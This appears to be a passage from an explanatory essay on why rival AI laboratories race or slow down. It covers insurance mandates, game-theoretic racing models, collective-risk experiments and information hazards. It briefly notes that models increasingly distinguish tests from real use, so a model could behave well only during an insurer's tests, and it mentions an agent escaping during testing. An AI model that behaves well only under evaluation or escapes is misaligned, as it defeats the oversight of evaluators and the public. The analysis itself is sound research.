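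Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and Trout thinks suitable insurance is unlikely to develop by itself. He proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophe, under rules that lead to a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each laboratory would have a financial interest in how carefully the others behaved. The mandate would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A captive would add no outside money to what the company could pay, and it would have no access to other laboratories' evidence. Trout thinks a broad mandate with shallow cover and few restrictions would be worse.

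Even a specialised insurer would have no past catastrophes to learn from, so it would depend on tests and inspections to tell a careful laboratory from a careless one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A laboratory could therefore get a low premium for a model that behaved well only during the insurer's tests. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on experience with cybersecurity, are also sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

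Insurers can run out of money as well. If the $1 trillion company bought $100 billion of cover, the two together could pay for 11% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, compared with 10% before. Most of any reduction in risk would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, because the extra money would barely change the company's incentives. The premium would include nothing for extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions it required against smaller accidents also happened to prevent it.

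## When self-interested rivals slow down for a shared hazard

Suppose the laboratories have pooled their logs and agree on how dangerous their agents are, and each knows that the others agree. Each would still have to decide whether to slow down, and slowing down might not be in its interest.

### A risk that pays for one laboratory but not for three

Suppose three laboratories would each lose $400 billion in a disaster. One of them could earn $10 billion by speeding up, which would add one percentage point to the chance of the disaster. Its expected loss is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, so it comes out $6 billion ahead and speeds up. But the other two also expect to lose $4 billion each, so the three together expect to lose $12 billion for a gain of $10 billion. The $8 billion that falls on the other two is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on others and so does not enter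 the actor's calculation.

The other two laboratories face the same choice. The table shows what each can expect, in billions of dollars, if the risks add up.

| Laboratories that speed up | Result for each that speeds up | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | +6 | −4 |
| Two | +2 | −8 |
| Three | −2 | – |

Each laboratory is $6 billion better off if it speeds up, whatever the others do. So all three speed up, and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if none had. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the danger, and more evidence would change the result only if it changed these figures.

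A laboratory acting alone speeds up if its gain exceeds the added risk multiplied by its own loss. The three acting jointly would speed up only if the gain exceeded the added risk multiplied by their total loss. Individual and joint interests therefore conflict when the gain is between $4 billion and $12 billion. Greater danger can remove this conflict. If speeding up added three percentage points to the risk, each laboratory would itself expect to lose $12 billion and would hold back without any agreement.

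The number of laboratories also matters. If one company owned all three, it would count the whole $12 billion and hold back. If six laboratories split the same total stake, each would have $200 billion to lose and would count only $2 billion.

Most of the cost of a catastrophe would probably fall outside the industry. Suppose the disaster would also cost the rest of the world $20 trillion. Speeding up would then impose a further expected loss of $200 billion, which none of the laboratories counts. An agreement among them would not fix this, because they would jointly choose to speed up if it earned them $15 billion and their own expected loss was only $12 billion. Benefits can also fall outside the industry, for instance if faster progress brings new medicines, so a full calculation would not always favour going slower.

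Some of a laboratory's gain may come at its rivals' expense. If $8 billion of the $10 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the other two, the industry as a whole gains only $2 billion. The laboratory itself still gains $10 billion, so it still speeds up. When all three speed up, they win no customers from one another, and each gains $2 billion and expects to lose $12 billion.

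In the example, laboratories care only about money. Shah's claim that racing is a bad trade depends on the people who run them valuing their own lives more than a company would on financial grounds alone.

### Rivals that watch and respond

The laboratories in the example choose once, but real ones can watch their rivals and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms that can do this would slow down without government intervention. They compare *racing*, which means developing at full speed, with *pacing*, which means holding capability to what safety measures can handle. Their model has two firms and works as follows:

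1. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full speed and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold, the capability that safety measures can handle, rises at a fixed pace slower than full speed. Nothing the firms do affects it.
3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per year) stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety.
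4. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A pause therefore does not remove the danger at once, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up with it.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20% a year. If both race, both profits grow by about 10% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed, which the model writes as g = 0.5, both profits grow by about 5% a year when the firms pace. Fudenberg and Koh leave these quantities as symbols, so the numbers are only an illustration. With a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three regions:

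| Hazard above the threshold | What can last | General condition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β) |
| 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing | Hazard between the two limits |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing | Hazard above (1 − g)α |

"Can last" means that neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone. If the hazard changes with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

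In the lowest region, racing adds five percentage points a year to both firms' growth, which outweighs the added danger to them. Both firms therefore prefer to race, and a treaty between them would be useless. The race would be a mistake only because of losses to other people that the firms do not count.

Between 5% and 15%, both firms would be better off pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to. But if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up and then raced did about 1.5% worse than a leader that raced from the start. That small difference is enough to sustain a race that neither firm wants. The firms need a reason to trust each other here, since neither would want to break the arrangement once it was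 in place.

In the highest region, it is in the leader's own interest to slow down, even without a treaty or threat. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows to the threshold removes all of the danger, both to its own profits and to its rival. It gives up 15% a year in growth to avoid a hazard greater than 15%, which is worthwhile even if the rival never slows down.

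### Why restraint has to start early and in the open

Firms that are too far past the threshold may not pause even when the danger is great. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and firms discount future profits by 12% a year. Under the pacing plan, two equally advanced firms would pause if they were less than about 2.1 years of full-speed work above the threshold. Safety would need a little over four years to catch up from that point. If the firms were further ahead, they would keep racing, because a longer pause would sacrifice more growth and still leave them in danger for most of it. A group that takes years to notice a danger could therefore pass the point where self-interest would make it pause.

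Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less by holding back. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example, the two limits would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. A hazard of 10% would then rule out permanent racing. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger comes late in a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that firms see each other's progress immediately. Firms use their newest models internally before releasing them, so in this version a firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay. A firm could break from pacing, race unseen for a year and build a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. Its rival could start racing once it found out, but would not close the gap.

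How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. With the same illustrative numbers, pacing works with a delay of up to about 17 months if the hazard is 6% a year, but only about three and a half months if it is 5.2%. Above 15%, pacing works whatever the delay, and below 5% it never works. Even firms that agree completely about the danger may therefore need evidence about one another. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, working inside each company.

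The model leaves out several difficulties. It assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. In the version with delays, it also assumes that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, which would be wrong for an agent that escaped during testing. And it includes only two firms, so a leader can wait without wondering whether a third will overtake it.

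### A contest for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds.

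Gan separates two reasons for going too fast. The first is the externality, because a laboratory that slows alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard but bears the full loss from its delay. The second is the contest, because a laboratory that slows alone is less likely to win the prize. If all three slowed together, their odds of winning would not change.

To compare these, Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it:

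required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a *common rule*, which binds every actor to one limit at once, only impatience remains, so the laboratories would accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

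| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the table is the one that would maximize the laboratories' combined profits. It leaves out the customers who would have to wait for better models and everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm.

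### How far to trust the numbers

The figures in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories in the model chose that share. So the model shows that impatience and the externality alone could not explain laboratories racing this fast at such a high level of danger, but it does not show that they will race this fast.

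In Gan's calculation, the contest and the externality multiply each other, so the share of the danger due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

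Gan also repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowered to 3.8%. In this case, removing the contest first closed 69% of the gap, and the contest's average share fell to 44%, less than the externality's. When he varied other assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first still closed at least 83% of the gap. The common rule stretched a 36-month takeoff to 84 months. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest made laboratories settle on the 50% share, and at the original strength they raced even faster.

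The contest-based explanation fails entirely when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. At 10%, another month of delay is worth only 0.63%, while laboratories with no prize to win require 0.75%. Even without a contest, they would race faster than Gan assumed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk used in his model. A common rule would still slow the laboratories at a 10% risk, since 0.63% is more than the 0.25% it requires.

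Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back when the danger is great, but Gan's laboratories do not, even at a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two assumptions help explain the difference. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all of the danger comes from the most capable firm, so that firm can remove it alone. In Gan's, each laboratory is a separate source of danger, and two thirds of the danger remains if one stops. Gan's laboratories also choose one share of computing power and keep it throughout, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back or respond when one speeds up. Which model fits better depends partly on the kind of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's is the better fit for a dangerous new ability that might appear first at the leading laboratory, and Gan's for an agent with a known fault, which any of several laboratories could release.

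### More laboratories, open findings and one that holds back

In Gan's model, two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on capability and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would go as fast as they could and face 81%. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

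Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model fragmentation differently in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). Their developers make a single, final decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first. According to Gan, in their model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, added laboratories bring their own computing power, so his result does not depend on a fixed pool. Both papers find that more rivals can make a race more dangerous, but neither settles whether fewer laboratories would be better overall, since a merger could also raise prices and concentrate power.

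If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so it would shift the danger and the arrival date for all of them at once. The laboratories would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this because findings come out late, laboratories keep some of them private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. Publishing findings also differs from the openness that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, since a laboratory could show an evaluator how capable its model is without telling anyone how to build it.

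Restraint by one laboratory alone achieves much less than the common rule. If one laboratory cut its share to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder cut to 10% would lower the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three laboratories made it. The rivals do not speed up in these cases, although critics of unilateral restraint might fear that they would. But whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize relative to everything else they have at stake.

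Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each laboratory gains as much as before by speeding up, and the race does not slow. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4%. The model does not include the audits, so these figures cannot be used to predict how well they will work.

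### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

Companies that use AI face a similar problem when they could learn more by waiting. Suppose adopting an AI system would bring a company $100 million in benefits over ten years. There is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would do $500 million of harm, of which the company would bear $100 million. After a year, trials elsewhere will show whether the fault exists, but waiting would cost the company $10 million in lost benefits.

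For society, adopting now is worth $100 million minus an expected $50 million of harm, or $50 million. Waiting is worth $81 million, because it gives a 90% chance of getting the remaining $90 million safely. But the company expects to bear only $10 million of the harm, so it adopts at once, since adopting now is worth $90 million to it and waiting is worth the same $81 million.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this kind of choice across many industries in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous. It does best to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up the longer no disaster occurs. Companies that do not bear all of the damage adopt it inefficiently. Under some conditions, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. If its potential damage grows with its productivity,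 adopting it before the danger is clear puts more at risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that regulating every industry alike helps but usually can't produce the best outcome.

### Races played for money

Experiments can test how people behave in a race, although the main one from 2026 leaves out the shared hazard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company. Each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won a £2 prize.

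Unsafe choices carried a private risk, but only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers analysed 338 players. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted before collecting any data that people would play more safely at 90%. A separate test of risk preference did not predict players' choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That increase is hard to interpret because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. It was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for such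 differences between the groups.

The payoffs help explain why danger had so little effect. If two players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each earns 59 of the game's units. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the switch is worth about 99 units on average. Players therefore had good reason to take a little risk at every level of danger.

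The rival's behavior mattered more. In one version of the analysis, players had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to choose Unsafe, which is the finding the paper is named for. But that link appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. Both patterns need a fresh test, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed.

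Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers. Over the first five rounds, the models differed far more from one another than the human groups had:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
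| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, another version of Gemini, fell between the last two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so it responded to danger much more sharply than people did. The researchers ran races with three to five players with only two of the models, and adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

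These results are a weak guide to how an AI system would behave if a company relied on it for strategy. Telling a model to act as a risk-taking executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked a smaller model outside the seven and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

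Both experiments show how a rival can make a private gamble more attractive. But no choice in the game put the other player at risk, so the experiments cannot show whether players would hold back to avoid a disaster that hit everyone.

### When self-interest is enough

Self-interest is more likely to slow laboratories down when:

- speeding up would cost a laboratory more in expected losses of its own than it would gain
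- the danger comes mostly from the most capable system, so its developer can remove it by slowing down
- safety research advances quickly, so waiting costs little
- capability is not yet far beyond what safety measures can handle
- laboratories can see each other's progress early enough to respond

It is more likely to fail when:

- most of the losses would fall outside the industry
- much of the gain from speed comes from beating rivals to a prize
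- several laboratories are separate sources of danger, so one that stops leaves most of it in place
- pacing would suit every laboratory, but each expects the others to race
- a laboratory can build a lasting lead before anyone notices
- companies can adopt a system before its harms are known and leave others to bear most of them

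## When more information helps a group avoid disaster, and when it does not

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know how capable an AI can become before it outruns safety measures, but real laboratories do not know their *danger threshold*, which is the level of capability, or of lack of precaution, beyond which catastrophe becomes likely. They are also unsure how bad a catastrophe would be and how advanced their rivals are. Learning any of these things might help them avoid disaster, but in some experiments and models extra information makes no difference, and in others it makes disaster more likely.

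### Groups that must reach a target together

In a collective-risk dilemma, each member of a group decides how much to contribute towards a shared target. If the group falls short, everyone risks a loss, including those who contributed generously. Each member would like the group to succeed but would prefer the others to contribute.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

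| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each student's average result if all give €20 | Each student's average result if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the students were better off if their group missed the target. Half the groups still missed it when the risk was 90%, even though success was then worth five times as much as giving nothing and every student knew the target and the risk.

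### Why the place of the threshold matters so much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when a group doesn't know the target or the size of the loss. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. In the basic game, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips.

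Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and others knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips. Every value in these ranges was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the actual value after the students had bought their chips. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
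|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Place of the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of success, and the best of them had a 20% chance. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in climate talks. In 2009, countries endorsed a 2°C limit on warming but then pledged emissions cuts too small to meet it.

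The groups behaved so differently because a student's chips could be *pivotal*, or decide the result, only when the threshold was fairly certain. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each. The tenth student must then buy 15 too, or each student loses €15. Buying one chip fewer would save her only €0.95, the chip's price minus the €0.05 it would have paid her. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change her decision, because the loss still averages €15.

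If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip. With the €0.05 payment, she gets €0.20 for her €1, so she is better off not buying. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so the group would do best to buy all 200.

The size of a danger still matters. Most of Milinski's groups failed when the risk was lower, and at 10% they had good reason not to contribute. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a fair share of 15 chips cost €6, so even the smallest possible loss of €10 was worth avoiding, and learning the exact figure would not have changed a sensible student's choice. Better evidence about the size of a hazard would be more useful to a laboratory that didn't yet know whether the hazard was worth avoiding.

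### How narrow the uncertainty must become

The same reasoning gives a limit on how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. If the range of possible thresholds is 10 chips wide, each chip in the range removes a tenth of the chance of losing €15. That is worth €1.50, more than the €0.95 a student saves by not buying it. If the range is 20 chips wide, each chip is worth only €0.75. Cooperation can therefore last only if:

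width of the range ≤ loss ÷ (price of a chip − what it pays its buyer)

With these numbers, the limit is 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
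|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. Narrowing it to 10 made four groups safe and gave each of the other six at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster.

Laboratories could therefore learn a good deal about the threshold by pooling evidence and still not change what they do. Suppose each of the five laboratories had an independent estimate with a range 100 chips wide. Averaging the five would narrow the range to roughly 45 chips. Narrowing it to 16 chips would require about 40 equally good estimates.

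The limit grows with the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150, the limit would have been 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would have been narrow enough for cooperation. A laboratory that counted extinction as an enormous loss to itself could therefore cooperate under far more uncertainty than one that counted only its profits. It would still need to expect the others to do their part, because buying nothing is always a stable outcome in this game too.

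A slow-onset risk may not have a sharp threshold. If the chance of catastrophe rises smoothly with every missing precaution, each precaution lowers it only slightly, just as each chip did when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. The incentives are then the same as with an uncertain threshold, and research could not improve them by locating the threshold, because there isn't one.

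### A warning that arrives partway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew the range from the start and chose only once. Laboratories would more likely get a warning after years with little idea where the danger began. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested that situation with 240 people, again in groups of six playing ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold.

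Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups that knew only the wide range unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
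| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after five rounds | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after five rounds | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly led people to give more in the later rounds. But with only ten groups of each kind, the rise in the chance of success from 42% to 61% could be luck. Just two of the ten groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 needed to be safe, although that was only $22 per player.

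Threshold uncertainty did less harm here than in the one-round game, where it left groups with almost no chance of avoiding disaster. Seeing what others gave in each round may have helped players trust one another, but the games also differed in group size and in what players could lose.

### Paying to learn the threshold

Laboratories could spend money to find out where danger begins, for example by testing how AI systems behave as they become more capable. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models groups of eight whose members each have the same endowment and can contribute a tenth of it. If the number of contributors falls below a threshold, each member may lose the endowment. Members can pay to learn the threshold exactly.

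A contribution is pivotal only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. For a given threshold, the average gain from contributing is:

gain = endowment × (risk of loss × chance of being pivotal − cost of contributing as a share of the endowment)

In symbols, this is ΔΠ(M) = b[r × Piv(M) − c], where M is the threshold. A member who doesn't know the threshold has to make one choice for all possible thresholds. A member who knows it can contribute only when the gain is positive. The value of the information is the difference between the two:

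value of information = average gain when choosing with the threshold known − average gain from the best single choice

or V = E[max(ΔΠ(M), 0)] − max(E[ΔΠ(M)], 0), where E is the average over the possible thresholds, and not contributing counts as a gain of zero.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million at stake, the risk of loss is 90% and contributing costs $10 million. The threshold is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, the laboratory has a 50% chance of being pivotal, so contributing gains an average of $45 million, or $35 million after the cost. If it is high, the laboratory cannot be pivotal, so contributing wastes $10 million. Without knowing the threshold, the laboratory would contribute and gain $12.5 million on average. If it knew the threshold, it would contribute only when the threshold was low and gain $17.5 million on average, so the information is worth $5 million.

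The information would still be worth only $5 million if the laboratory had $10 billion at stake. The laboratory would contribute anyway, so its only gain from the information is a 50% chance of avoiding a wasted $10 million. If a laboratory would otherwise not contribute, the information lets it contribute when doing so is worthwhile. But without the information, it held back because the average waste exceeded the average gain, so the average gain it can now collect is smaller than that waste. Neither laboratory can waste more than the cost of contributing, so the information is never worth more to either than that cost.

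Members of the model's population tend to copy those who do better. When information cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups succeeded more often than without it at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, few members bought it and groups did worse.

Members who bought information did not profit from it, even when it was cheap. They followed crude rules, such as contributing only if the group needed at least four contributors, and did not consider whether their own contribution was likely to decide the outcome. They would have earned more by making one fixed choice, even if the information had been free. Yet many successful groups would have failed without the informed members' contributions. A laboratory that compared only its own costs and benefits could therefore decline to buy information that the group needed.

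Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yan Xu and Lennart Stangenberg in which players could pay to learn an uncertain threshold. Groups reached the threshold more often when players had this option, and more often still when players could see who had paid.

### Sharing, relaying and lying

In another version of the model, any information a member buys is shared with the whole group. One informed member can then guide everyone, and groups start to succeed at lower levels of risk. But members also have a reason to let someone else pay, just as laboratories have a reason to let others search for faults. Members who pay earn less than those who wait for free information when risk is low, but more when risk is higher, because a member who waits may end up in a group where nobody has paid.

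Fernández Domingos and colleagues also arranged 100 members in a network where each had seven neighbours and could pass on what they heard. Relaying information usually made groups slightly more successful, even though fewer members then paid for it. Random errors in the messages did little harm, because some made the threshold seem too high and others too low.

False reports that no contributions were necessary did far more damage. One source of such reports lowered the success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, and five lowered it by 14 to 16. In a network where high thresholds were likely, 20 sources cut the success rate from 81% to 12%. Twenty members who contributed nothing and sent no messages cut it to 41%, so part of the fall came from the sources' own failure to contribute. In networks where some members had many more connections than others, sources of false reports did 1.5 to 3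 times as much damage when placed at the best-connected positions as when placed at random.

Members who bought accurate information limited the spread of false reports. False reports reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% of members bought information, but only 6% when more than 15% did. Success recovered after the false sources were gone, though this took thousands of rounds of copying after the largest attack.

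The model assumes that anyone can pay to learn the exact threshold, but no laboratory can do that for AI. If research only narrowed the range of possible thresholds, Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a group could pay for the research, share the findings honestly and still not cooperate.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race worse

Information about rivals raises a different problem. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask whether teams racing to build the first powerful AI are safer when they know one another's capabilities. Their model, which also appeared as a journal article in 2016, works as follows:

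1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between zero and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Otherwise it succeeds.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

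A larger μ means that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
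| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger depends on how close the race is. Suppose e is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

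When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. A weak team is less likely to win as μ rises, so in the table private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when μ is 3. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally adds to the danger, except that when enmity and μ are both low, the race is safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

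In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that the result depends on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In their own two-team model, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a setting called decisiveness. Disclosure leads teams to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are level. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck matters more, cutting corners brings less advantage, and public knowledge is often safer.

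The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners, and each team has a reason to rely on the other's precautions.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. According to Emery and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the American government to delay so that scientists could check whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. But better information might not have slowed the project, which went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

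### Why visibility can still help rivals slow down

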